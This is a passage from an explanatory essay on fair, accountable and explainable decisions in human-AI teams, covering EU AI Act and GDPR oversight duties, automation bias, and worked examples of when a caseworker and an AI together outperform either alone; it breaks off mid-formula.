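# Fair, Accountable, Transparent and Explainable Decisions in Human-Machine Teams

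## What a human-machine decision team is and what is asked of it

A human-machine team that makes decisions about people consists of one or more people and an AI system working on the same decision. Usually the person makes the final choice, and the system provides decision support in the form of a score, recommendation, ranking, draft or summary. Judges in parts of the United States see a risk score when they set bail, and child-protection staff use one when they choose which families to investigate. Doctors, lenders, recruiters and benefit offices also use decision support. Lawmakers, professional bodies and researchers ask that such decisions be fair, accountable, transparent and explainable.

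Someone loses a benefit because of the final decision, which depends on a caseworker, a screen layout and office rules as well as a model. Yet people usually make these demands of the AI system alone.

A human-machine decision team is a team only in a loose sense. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviewed 53 experimental papers and found the field's definitions so abstract that they hardly distinguish an AI teammate from a tool. In the largest group in the sample, 18 of 54 studies, a single AI advises a single human, and only the human may make the final decision. Either could in principle do the job alone, so an evaluation can compare the human alone, the AI alone and the team. Complementarity means that the team does better than either one alone.

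### How a decision gets made

In a hypothetical benefits office, an applicant sends in a form, some payslips and a letter saying that a job ended last week. The office's AI system receives the applicant's income, household size and earlier claims, but not the letter, because nobody built a field for it. The system uses these fields to compute an output, such as a 35% probability that the applicant is eligible. The office's software displays the output on a screen, perhaps as a red "refuse" label with the two fields that counted most. The caseworker looks at the screen and the file, forms a judgement, and grants or refuses the benefit, which determines whether the applicant can pay the rent.

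The letter is an example of what a person can add. In *AI in training* (2024), from the Dutch applied research institute TNO, TNO's Tjeerd Schoonderwoerd gives a medical example: no doctor would tell a wheelchair user to take up running, but a system that has only the data might, until someone teaches it not to. The office is invented, but the setting is real, and *Rethinking the Loop* (2025), from the Center for Democracy & Technology and Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, deals entirely with human oversight of AI in public benefits.

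The order of the steps varies, and it affects how well the user can assess the AI's answer. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a review of 105 articles, identified 131 sequences of interaction between a user and an AI. In 67 of them, the user saw the AI's answer together with the problem. The user committed to a first answer before seeing the AI's in only 28. A caseworker who has already written down "grant" can compare the red label with their own judgment, while one who sees the label and the file together has no earlier judgment to compare it with. Having the first answer also lets an evaluator see whether the advice changed the user's decision.

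Reliance is how far the person's final decision follows the AI's advice, and an override is a final decision that departs from the AI's recommendation. Neither is good or bad in itself. In a trial described in *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judging, judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, but error rates did not differ significantly from those in the control group. The 70% figure does not measure whether the judges followed the right recommendations. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The best-known failure of appropriate reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, even when it is wrong. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less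 likely to step in on the least accurate recommendations, where intervention was most needed.

### The forms that advice takes

A score is a prediction without an instruction about what to do. Some scores are simple enough to calculate by hand. The Public Safety Assessment, which more than 40 US counties use before trial, adds up whole-number weights for nine risk factors.

A recommendation combines a prediction with a policy, because somebody has to choose the level of risk at which the advice changes. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separates the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction. Judges in Kentucky already had risk predictions for defendants when, in June 2011, a new policy recommended that they not require money bail where the predicted risk was low or moderate. The policy did not change how risk was calculated. For cases near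 the cut-off, the recommendation raised the share of lenient decisions by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points from a base of 16%, an increase of roughly 30 to 40%. The estimate is a range because the policy also required judges to consider the predictions, which Albright calculates they had done in only about 80% of cases before. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces if police rearrest a released defendant, because some of it goes to whoever designed the recommendation. The data fit this explanation but are not direct evidence of the judges' reasoning.

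An AI used as a second reader gives its opinion after the person has formed one. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), a study of language-model support for diagnosis, lists this among the common arrangements in medicine, along with AI that answers first and AI that responds only when a physician asks.

Rankings put people in order, as recruiting software does with candidates. They most affect the people at the bottom of the list, which a busy recruiter may never reach. In a 2026 paper announced by NERDS, a Danish research group, Mesut Kaya and Toine Bogers compared gender bias in candidate recommendations made by humans, by algorithms and by the two together. They say such empirical comparisons are still scarce.

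Language models return prose, such as a summary of the file, a draft letter or an answer to the caseworker's question. An agent, meaning a system that carries out several steps by itself, may also fetch the income records and check them against the rules before it reports. This can leave the caseworker less well informed than a score alone would, because a score still requires them to open the file, and a good-looking summary may lead them to skip it. If the summary leaves out the letter about the lost job, nothing on the screen shows that it is missing. Other tools don't give an answer. MedRIA, a medical assistant described in *Do I Trust the AI?*, suggests follow-up questions, and the physician decides whether to accept or add to them.

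Offices can also use deferral, a rule that sends some cases to the person and lets the AI decide the others without any human judgement.

### The four requirements

Statutes give these words narrower meanings, but the ordinary ones are enough to start with.

**Fairness** requires that people in the same position get the same treatment and that no group bears more than its share of the mistakes. If the office wrongly refuses eligible people in group B twice as often as those in group A, there is an error-rate gap, which is a difference between two groups in how often the office makes a given kind of mistake about them. Even if the AI's recommendations contain no such gap, caseworkers can create one by overriding "grant" recommendations more readily when the applicant belongs to group B.

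Evidence supports this worry. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers a lender who rejects an applicant the model rated a good risk, and cites evidence that most lender overrides are no better than random or favour already advantaged groups. An earlier version of the bail study, Albright (2024), found that Black defendants in Kentucky gained less from a lenient recommendation than white defendants with identical risk scores. Most of this gap came from differences between judges, as those who saw more Black defendants were less likely to respond to the recommendation.

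People sometimes narrow a gap that a model would have left wide, so *Learning Representational Disparities* (2025) goes too far in generalising that people depart from ostensibly fair predictions in systematically biased ways. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have had a screening score since 2016. According to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), full automation would have meant investigating 68% of Black children and 50% of white children between August 2016 and May 2018. The workers, who could see the score, investigated 50% and 43%, which reduced the gap from 18 percentage points to 7. These rates do not show which children needed a visit, so a smaller gap in investigations does not necessarily mean a smaller gap in mistakes. However, an audit of the score alone would have given the wrong figure for the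 county.

**Accountability** means that an identifiable person or body must justify a decision, answer for it and put it right. When the office wrongly refuses someone, a named official has to reopen the file, give reasons and pay the arrears. Responsibility is harder to assign when a person and a machine both contribute. The caseworker can point to the red label, and the software supplier can reply that the caseworker decided. If Albright is right about cover, some decision-makers welcome this ambiguity. Doctors tend to be clearer about their responsibility. Jildau Bouwman, a senior scientist at TNO, reports that they care less about a computer's analysis than about how it arrived at it, since they remain ultimately responsible. But signing off on a decision does little to make someone accountable if they had ninety seconds and no practical way to disagree. Meaningful human control therefore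 requires that a person can understand, influence and answer for what the system does.

**Transparency**, which is often confused with explainability, concerns the arrangement as a whole. It means that the people affected, and the public, can find out that an AI system is in use, what data it takes, how often it errs and how much weight its output carries. The office is transparent if its letters mention the system and its website gives the error rates. However, it might publish the model's error rate instead of its own, and the two can differ because caseworkers override the model in some cases and follow it in others.

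**Explainability** concerns the single case. An explanation is information about why the AI gave its output, shown to the decision-maker, the person affected or an auditor. "With a monthly income 200 euros lower, the output would have been *grant*" is an explanation an applicant can check against a payslip. But if the caseworker refused for another reason, an accurate explanation of the output doesn't tell the applicant why they were refused. The caseworker may also never have read the explanation. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded scores in the middle of the range and attended to the extreme ones. We shouldn't assume that workers who disregard a score read its explanation.

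### FATE and the word "teaming"

The field's main conference, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, has three of the four words in its name. TNO used "fair", "transparent" and "explainable" in the title of its work on FATE, a general decision-support system that it adapts to different fields. Part of the background is the Dutch childcare-allowance affair. As TNO's *Fair decision making in justice with AI* describes, the tax administration's blind adherence to strict rules left thousands of parents facing fraud allegations for years.

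*The FATE System Iterated* (de Boer, Vethman and colleagues, 2022) describes the four research parts of FATE. One produces explanations and another looks for bias in the outputs. A third, called co-learning, lets users correct the system while they learn from it. The last, secure learning, protects personal data, which explanations can expose because some methods explain a result by showing a record from the training data, and that record may be a real patient's. The system has three kinds of user. A researcher sets the legal and ethical conditions, a consultant such as a doctor advises, and a subject such as a patient receives the advice.

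The first large case was type 2 diabetes. TNO illustrates it with Ayla, a Turkish-Dutch woman of almost 60 at high risk of the disease. She should get advice that fits her background and an explanation in language she can understand. The model had linked the disease to being a woman, so the team had to specify that becoming a man is not advice a patient can follow.

In the second case, set in a court, a public prosecutor enters the text of a new legal case, and the system assigns it to a topic such as murder or manslaughter and suggests the five most similar older cases. It finds them by turning each text into a vector (a list of numbers) and measuring how closely the vectors point in the same direction. The system explains the classification by listing the words whose removal would move the case to another topic. The prosecutor can object to the classification, and researchers see the collected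 objections and may change the model.

The reported evaluation was thin. De Boer and colleagues built and checked their storyboard using an interview with one expert, a solicitor general. They also ran three experiments on gender bias with Dutch criminal cases from 2020. In the most practical one, they took 100 non-violent cases with male defendants and 100 with female defendants, and asked the system for ten similar cases for each. Violent cases made up 3.0% of the suggestions for the men and 4.1% for the women, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.21). They acknowledge that stronger claims about bias would need more experiments, and report that one kind of user correction did not work as expected. Although the system was built around these requirements, they tested only some of its components, and did not test whether a prosecutor with FATE decides better, or more fairly,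 than one without it.

In defence, "human-machine teaming" covers a range from a commander who relies on experience to a machine that acts with no human intervention. A UK government concept note of May 2024, by Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle, places joint decisions in the middle, where people supply context, goals and limits, and machines process data and generate recommendations. Walker and Smeddle want joint decisions because data arrive faster than people can take them in, but they acknowledge that it is unclear who takes responsibility for the results of an AI model's errors. The same question arises in a benefits office, even though it has more time to decide than a commander.

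### One office, 1,000 applications

The invented office grants or refuses each of 1,000 applications. In this example, a careful later review establishes the right answer in every case. The counts below compare the decisions the caseworker would make alone with the AI's recommendations.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Caseworker right** | 700 | 100 |
| **Caseworker wrong** | 150 | 50 |

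The human caseworker alone decides 800 of the 1,000 cases correctly (80%), and the AI alone decides 850 correctly (85%). Of the 1,000 applicants, 800 are eligible, 400 in group A and 400 in group B, so an office that granted every application would also be right 80% of the time. It would never turn away an eligible person, but it would pay all 200 applicants who are not eligible. The caseworker makes a different mixture of mistakes. We cannot tell the two apart from the percentage of correct decisions, or see from it how wrong refusals are divided between groups A and B.

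The caseworker and the AI disagree in 250 cases, the 100 that only the caseworker gets right and the 150 that only the AI gets right. If the caseworker keeps the shared answer wherever they agree, the team's accuracy depends on how the caseworker settles those 250. Let *q* be the share settled correctly after seeing the advice. The team is then right in 700 + 250*q* cases. Perfect choices would give 950, and tossing a coin would give about 825, which is more than the caseworker alone gets right but fewer than the AI alone. Complementarity requires more than 850, so *q* must exceed 60%. A caseworker who always follows the AI settles exactly 60% correctly.

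In the remaining 50 cases both are wrong, and since there are only two possible answers, they give the same wrong answer. No disagreement prompts anyone to look again, so the office will learn of these mistakes only from outside the pair, for instance when an applicant appeals.

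## Finding out which legal duties apply

Under the EU's AI Act, a system that assesses benefit claims is high-risk whether or not a caseworker approves its output. But under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, the special rules on automated decisions depend on whether a person had a real part in the decision. Before an office can list its duties, it therefore has to establish what the decision is, whom it affects, whether a person really makes it, and who counts as the AI system's provider and who as its deployer.

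### Establishing the facts

It helps to start from the decision, because one office may run a dozen tools and the duties depend on what each is for. The invented office decides whether to grant or refuse a benefit. Annex III of the AI Act lists the high-risk uses. According to *Essential Services Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, such as contractors, use to evaluate eligibility for essential public assistance.

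Adding a caseworker does not change a system's classification either. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement cannot change. A provider can claim an exemption for a listed system that does only narrow procedural or preparatory work, or that improves something a person has already finished. But the exemption does not cover systems that profile people by automatically evaluating personal aspects such as their economic situation. An eligibility estimate of 35%, computed from income, household size and earlier claims, is almost certainly profiling.

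Under the draft, the Commission would also treat several tools as a single system when their joint output materially influences the decision. For example, one model might fetch the income records, another summarise the file and a third produce the score. A summary that leaves out the letter about the lost job could well materially influence the decision, so an office shouldn't assume that its summarising tool only does clerical work.

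These decisions affect the applicants and often others in their households. Most of the rights below apply only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and refusing a benefit clearly qualifies.

Whether a person really decides depends on working practice, so a job description that gives caseworkers the final say is weak evidence. It is more useful to know what they open before deciding, how long they have, and what happens to those who disagree with the red label.

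Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, sets out the two legal roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. An office that uses software it bought is a deployer. If it commissions a system and runs it under its own name, it is also a provider.

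An office can also become a provider by accident. If it uses a general-purpose chatbot to judge eligibility, it has given the tool a high-risk purpose and becomes the provider under Article 25 of the Act. The company that made the chatbot must normally help by handing over documentation and disclosing known limitations, unless it had clearly specified that its product was not to be turned into a high-risk system. The office should therefore read the terms before it experiments.

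### What the AI Act requires of a high-risk system

Five articles matter most to a joint decision. The European Commission's online service desk has a page for each: *Article 13* on information for deployers, *Article 14* on human oversight, *Article 26* on deployers' duties, *Article 27* on impact assessment and *Article 86* on explanations.

Article 13 requires instructions for the office, not the applicant. They must state the system's purpose, its expected accuracy and the metric used, known circumstances that could lower that accuracy, and the oversight measures. Where appropriate, they must also state how the system performs for particular groups of people. In the worked example, the supplier could truthfully report the AI's 85% accuracy, but it does not know how accurate the office's final decisions are.

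Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it does not work as expected, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations for people to decide on.

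Requiring awareness of automation bias is a modest demand, because a caseworker can know about the bias and still accept a wrong "refuse" when tired. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes responsibility for the problem as divided asymmetrically between providers and deployers. The wording of Article 14 supports this, since the provider must enable awareness, although the deployer sets the caseload and targets. The article's general requirement of effective oversight may be more useful. Suppose the office's software lets caseworkers accept a refusal with one click but makes them write a page of justification to override it. They can formally reject the advice, but it would be hard to defend that design as effective oversight.

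Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. The office must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. A public authority may not use a system that is missing from the EU's database of high-risk systems. The office must also tell applicants that it uses the system on them, even if the system only assists a human decision.

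The letter about the lost job raises a duty in Article 26, which requires the office to ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If the office chose the input fields, leaving out recent changes in employment looks like a failure to do this. If the supplier fixed the fields, the office has a better defence under this clause, but it must still monitor the system and can hardly claim not to know what its applicants send in.

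Before first use, a public body must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights. Article 27 requires the assessment to describe the process, the period and frequency of use, the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, the oversight measures, and the plan for handling complaints and any harm. The body sends the results to the national supervisor and updates the assessment when the facts change. Since 2026, it may refer to its data protection impact assessment or copy in the relevant parts instead of writing them again.

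Checking for unequal treatment can require data that the office would otherwise avoid holding. If groups A and B in the example were ethnic groups, the office would need to know who belongs to which. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, allows deployers of high-risk systems to process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only if the processing is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. The office must also tightly control access to the data and delete it once it has corrected the bias. The new rule does not oblige anyone to look for bias.

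Finally, Article 86 gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right still applies when a caseworker is involved. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumers' organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must be good enough for people to challenge the decision effectively. That is a sensible test for the office's letters. "Our system assisted the caseworker" would fail it because it gives an applicant nothing to dispute. An applicant who reads "we counted no change in your employment" can tell that someone missed their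 letter about the change.

### When the duties begin

Most of these duties are not yet in force. The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include the benefits system. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, dated 8 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027. The start date is 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems that are products, or safety components of products, under the EU laws listed in Annex I.

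The high-risk rules will apply to a system that was on the market or in service before the relevant start date only if its design changes significantly after that date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A public office that installs its system in 2027 and leaves its design unchanged could therefore have until 2030, while one that buys a new type of system in 2028 must comply from the first day.

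The delay happened largely because companies can show compliance most easily by following official technical standards, and hardly any exist. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one relevant standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

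The start date of Article 86, which gives a right to an explanation, is less clear. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On that reading, the right has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right depends on the system being high-risk, and the article that defines high-risk systems is in the postponed part, so the right may be postponed too. The transitional rule for older systems also delays the whole Act except its prohibitions, not just Chapter III. Both readings seem arguable until a court chooses one, but an office that can already explain its decisions loses little by doing so now.

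Providers and deployers already have a general duty to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, though the 2026 amendment to the Act clarified that they need not guarantee any particular level of it. The GDPR has applied since 2018 and is currently the law that matters most in the office.

### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. A benefits office would normally need the third exception. The Commission proposed rewording the article in November 2025, so an office should check the current text.

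Almost any organisation can put a person at the end of a process and claim that its decisions are not "solely" automated. The Court of Justice of the European Union made that claim harder to defend in December 2023, in SCHUFA (C-634/21). A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which would not tell her which factors it had weighed or how heavily. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

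The court disagreed and held that computing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had worked out the score.

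The ruling matters to any team in which one organisation produces scores and another uses them to make decisions. If an outside company computed the office's eligibility estimates and the caseworkers drew strongly on them, the company could be taking automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22. The court set no numerical threshold for "strongly". SCHUFA concerned contracts, so applying it to public benefits is an inference, but the court's reasoning about the gap in protection fits benefits well too.

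In February 2025, the same court ruled on what an explanation must contain, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because an automated check rated her creditworthiness too low. The GDPR's right of access, in Article 15(1)(h), entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Sending the algorithm or a detailed account of every computational step is not enough, because the customer could not use it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. The example in the previous section, in which an income 200 euros lower would have produced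 "grant", is an explanation of this kind.

A company that claims trade secrecy must still submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to know.

AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, points out that the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where the GDPR does not already provide one. When a person really makes the decision with an AI system's help, the GDPR right may well not apply, and Article 86 is meant to cover those cases.

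### What regulators accept as human involvement

European data protection authorities set out their test for human oversight in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions. Oversight must be more than a token gesture. The person overseeing a decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data. A caseworker who sees only the label and the two fields that counted most would struggle to meet this test, because the relevant data include a letter that isn't on the screen.

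The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires organisations to consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, and it lets ministers specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count. In guidance issued before the Act, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, advised that reviewers should weigh and interpret the recommendation, consider other factors, and be able to go against it.

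The British Act also changed the consequences of failing the test. Organisations may now take most significant decisions by machine alone if they inform people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. They therefore have less reason to pretend that their caseworkers make these decisions. Decisions using sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, remain tightly restricted.

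The California privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making technology, final since September 2025, apply when a business uses a system to replace or substantially replace human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, review it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. If any of these conditions is not met, the business must give people a notice, access to information about the decision, and usually a way to opt out. Businesses that already use such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules bind companies, so they would cover a lender but not a California public benefits office using the same software.

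The three tests are worded differently, but each checks for knowledge, authority and attention to something besides the machine's output. None sets a minimum time per case or a minimum override rate, so much remains open to dispute.

Colorado's 2024 AI law covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision so, as under the AI Act, having a human reviewer did not take a system out of scope. Governor Jared Polis asked legislators to improve the law when he signed it. In August 2025, legislators postponed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026 without settling the dispute over its content. The 2024 text may therefore not reflect present duties, and an organisation with applicants in Colorado should work from the state's current code.

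### The benefits office under two kinds of review

In the first scenario, the office's caseworkers open every file, read the letters, and can grant a claim against the system's advice without asking anyone. In the second, they approve each coloured label in about ten seconds, so one caseworker could clear all 1,000 applications in under three hours. The table assumes that the AI Act's high-risk duties have begun to apply.

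| | Caseworkers review every file | Caseworkers approve in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| **Class under the AI Act** | High-risk | High-risk |
| **GDPR Article 22** | Probably does not apply to the office's decision | Probably applies, so the office needs a law that authorises automated decisions with safeguards |
| **Source of the right to an explanation** | Article 86 of the AI Act | Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR |
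| **Oversight duty in Article 26** | Met if caseworkers also have the training and support | Hard to meet, whatever training they have had |

An inspector who wants to know which column the office belongs in can learn far more from the cases where the caseworker alone and the AI alone would reach different answers than from how often caseworkers follow the advice overall. In the worked example, the two reach the same answer in 750 of the 1,000 cases, so a caseworker who never looked at the screen would still appear to follow the AI 75% of the time. If caseworkers side with the AI in all 250 of the other cases, and the logs record ten seconds per file, it becomes very hard to maintain that a person decided.

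However, passing the legal test does not make the decisions more accurate. The careful office will get fewer cases right than the one that rubber-stamps if its caseworkers settle less than 60% of the disagreements correctly. Here the GDPR protects the applicant's chance to have a person consider circumstances that the system cannot take into account, rather than accuracy. That chance is worth having, but an office that also wants accurate decisions will have to test for accuracy separately.

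### Whether people can do the overseeing

The best-known criticism of these rules is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. It found that people defer to bad advice, override good advice, and don't reliably catch errors. Green also argues that the policies do harm, because a promise of human review makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt and later lets the agency and the supplier blame the person who approved the output.

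Defenders of the European rules can reply that Green criticises merely placing a person next to a machine, and that the AI Act requires much more. Article 14 sets duties on design, and Article 26 requires that the people overseeing the system have competence, training, authority and support. The 2018 guidelines and the Californian checklist also require more than a reviewer's presence. An office that takes these duties seriously would have to redesign the screen, cut the caseload and protect staff who disagree with the system.

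This answers part of the criticism, because a ten-second approval fails every version of the test. But Green's main point is empirical, and legally requiring caseworkers to be competent does not make them able to tell a right recommendation from a wrong one. They may be experienced, trained and free to override the system, and still choose badly in the 250 cases where they disagree with it. Finding out whether training or better design can fix that requires evidence about how caseworkers rely on the system.

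Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, accepts that oversight policies often fail to prevent harm and looks for the remedy in relationships among people. On this view, a caseworker's ability to catch an error comes partly from talking to colleagues, the system's developers and applicants. An AI system can weaken that ability if its confident output makes people less inclined to ask a colleague. The account is plausible, and Article 14 almost entirely leaves out these relationships, but Banks offers it as a theory rather than a tested remedy.

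Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting a system, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case. Article 27 partly follows this approach by requiring the office to consider harm before first use and report to a supervisor. But for oversight, it requires the office only to describe how it will implement the measures. The office could write an accurate and complete description without knowing how many of the AI's 150 mistakes its caseworkers would catch.

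## Dividing the work between person and machine

The caseworkers' skill and the way the office divides the work both affect how many of the AI's 150 mistakes the caseworkers catch. The office has to decide whether the AI or a caseworker looks at a file first, whether either sees the other's answer, and which files no person opens.

### Ways to divide it

Most decision-support software shows the AI's output together with the case. This saves time, because a caseworker who starts from "grant, 92%" can check the few facts behind it instead of assessing the claim from scratch. If the AI is usually more accurate than the caseworker, relying on it also reduces errors. But the label may influence how the caseworker reads the file, and the office then makes the wrong decision in some of the 100 cases that only the caseworker would have got right.

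The office can instead have the caseworker record an answer before seeing the AI's, which is also a common remedy for overreliance. This requires a full reading of all 1,000 files but gives the office two separately formed opinions on each.

When the AI acts as a second reader, the office compares its finished answer with the caseworker's and reopens a file only if they differ. That would be 250 files, which a second caseworker with no earlier answer to defend could settle. The other 750 would close at once, including 50 in which both answers are wrong. This saves no labour, but it suits an office whose staff already read every file and want a check, and the office can easily drop the AI if it performs poorly.

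Deferral saves labour because nobody reads the files that the AI decides. These are usually the files it is confident about, meaning those where its probability is far from 50%. But the AI never received the letter about the lost job, so it can be 95% confident and wrong, and no caseworker would see the file. An office can also have caseworkers review exceptions, opening only the files that meet listed conditions, such as a very large claim or an attached letter. A rule that sends every file with a letter to a caseworker would catch this case, but only if somebody thought of the rule beforehand.

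*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) distinguishes delegation, in which one member alone makes the final judgement, from integration, in which both judge the case and someone has to combine the results. Delegation requires predicting which member will be right about a case, while integration requires a good way to settle disagreements.

### When a team can beat both members

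A team can do better than both its members only if they err on different cases and something indicates which of them is right.

The 50 cases that the caseworker and the AI both get wrong put the office's ceiling at 95%. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong in 20% × 15% = 3% of cases, or 30. The actual figure is 5%. Dividing the excess by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation between their errors:

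(0.05 − 0.20 × 0.15) / √(0.20 × 0.80 × 0.15 × 0.85) = 0.02 / 0.143 ≈ 0.14

With the same two accuracies, a correlation of zero would put the ceiling at 97%. At −0.21, the AI and the caseworker would never be wrong together, and the ceiling would be 100%. At 0.84, the highest correlation these accuracies allow, the caseworker would be wrong on every case the AI gets wrong, and the ceiling would be 85%, which the AI reaches alone. An AI trained on the caseworkers' past decisions would probably repeat many of their mistakes, which would raise the correlation.

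The ceiling assumes perfect choices. For actual choices, Campagner and colleagues prove that a team that keeps the shared answer whenever its members agree will beat both members if and only if two conditions hold. When the team chooses the person's answer over the AI's, that answer must be right more often than not, and the same must be true when it chooses the AI's answer over the person's.

Suppose that after seeing the advice, the caseworker keeps 70 of the 100 answers that only the caseworker had right, and switches to the AI's answer in 90 of the 150 cases that only the AI had right. The caseworker has then overruled the AI 130 times, 70 rightly and 60 wrongly, and given way 120 times, 90 rightly and 30 wrongly. Both conditions hold, and the team gets 700 + 70 + 90 = 860 cases right. Subtracting the wrong overrulings from the right ones gives the team's gain over the AI alone, 70 −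 60 = 10 cases, and the same subtraction for the times the caseworker gave way gives its gain over the caseworker alone, 90 − 30 = 60 cases.

Human-machine teams are less likely to outperform the AI alone than the person alone, and in practice they often fail to. Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven sets of clinical data in which clinicians first gave their own diagnosis. In three, the team was more accurate than either the clinicians or the AI alone. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and they overruled it wrongly more often than rightly. Radiologists reading knee scans with a simulated AI kept their own view against it 440 times and were right in 202. Their final accuracy was 77%, against 76% unaided and 80% for the AI. Endoscopists judging video clips of colorectal lesions were more accurate than the AI to begin with. They were right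 in 79% of the cases where they kept their own view against it, and their final accuracy was 80%, when neither they nor the AI exceeded 77% alone.

### Bounds on the gain

If each member of a team tends to be surer when correct, confidence is the obvious guide to who is right. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) combines confidence and error correlation in one theory. The theory gives each member a score, *d*, meant to capture how well that member's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its main theorem is that a rule that combines the two members' answers and confidences can beat both members if and only if the correlation between the members' errors is below a threshold, ρ*. Above that threshold, the members mostly disagree when both are unsure, so their confidence no longer helps in choosing between their answers.

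Below the threshold, the bounds on the gain depend on Δ*d*, the difference between the members' scores, and *e*, the error rate of the better member:

Δ*d* / (2√π × √(1 + Δ*d*²)) ≤ gain ≤ √(2/π) × √(Δ*d* × *e*)

Guo and colleagues tested the theory on 4,000 pairings of a person with an AI model, classifying images into 16 categories. Pairs below the threshold gained 4.2% on average, while those above it gained 0.3%, which is indistinguishable from zero. The gain also rose with the difference in *d*, from 2.1% in the lowest third to 5.8% in the highest.

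However, an office should not put its own figures into these formulas. The approximation for ρ* holds only when both members are barely better than chance. For accuracies of 80% and 85%, it gives a threshold of 3.15, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. When the members are equally accurate, it reduces to ρ* ≈ their accuracy, which rises as they improve, yet Guo and colleagues write that more accurate members need a lower correlation. With Δ*d* = 1, the lower bound would guarantee the office a gain of 20 percentage points over the AI, but the AI is wrong in only 15% of cases, so the gain cannot exceed 15 points. I trust the direction of these results more than the numbers. One step in the proof still applies to the office, because it amounts to the office's 60% threshold for settling disagreements, which the office can check by counting.

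Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a person who does not know how good the AI is, as often happens with a new model or a new task. The person estimates a quantity, and the benchmark is the person alone, not the better of the two. Someone who knew exactly how the AI's estimates relate to the truth could benefit from any new information in them. Without that knowledge, a guaranteed improvement requires

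γ < δ × *s*

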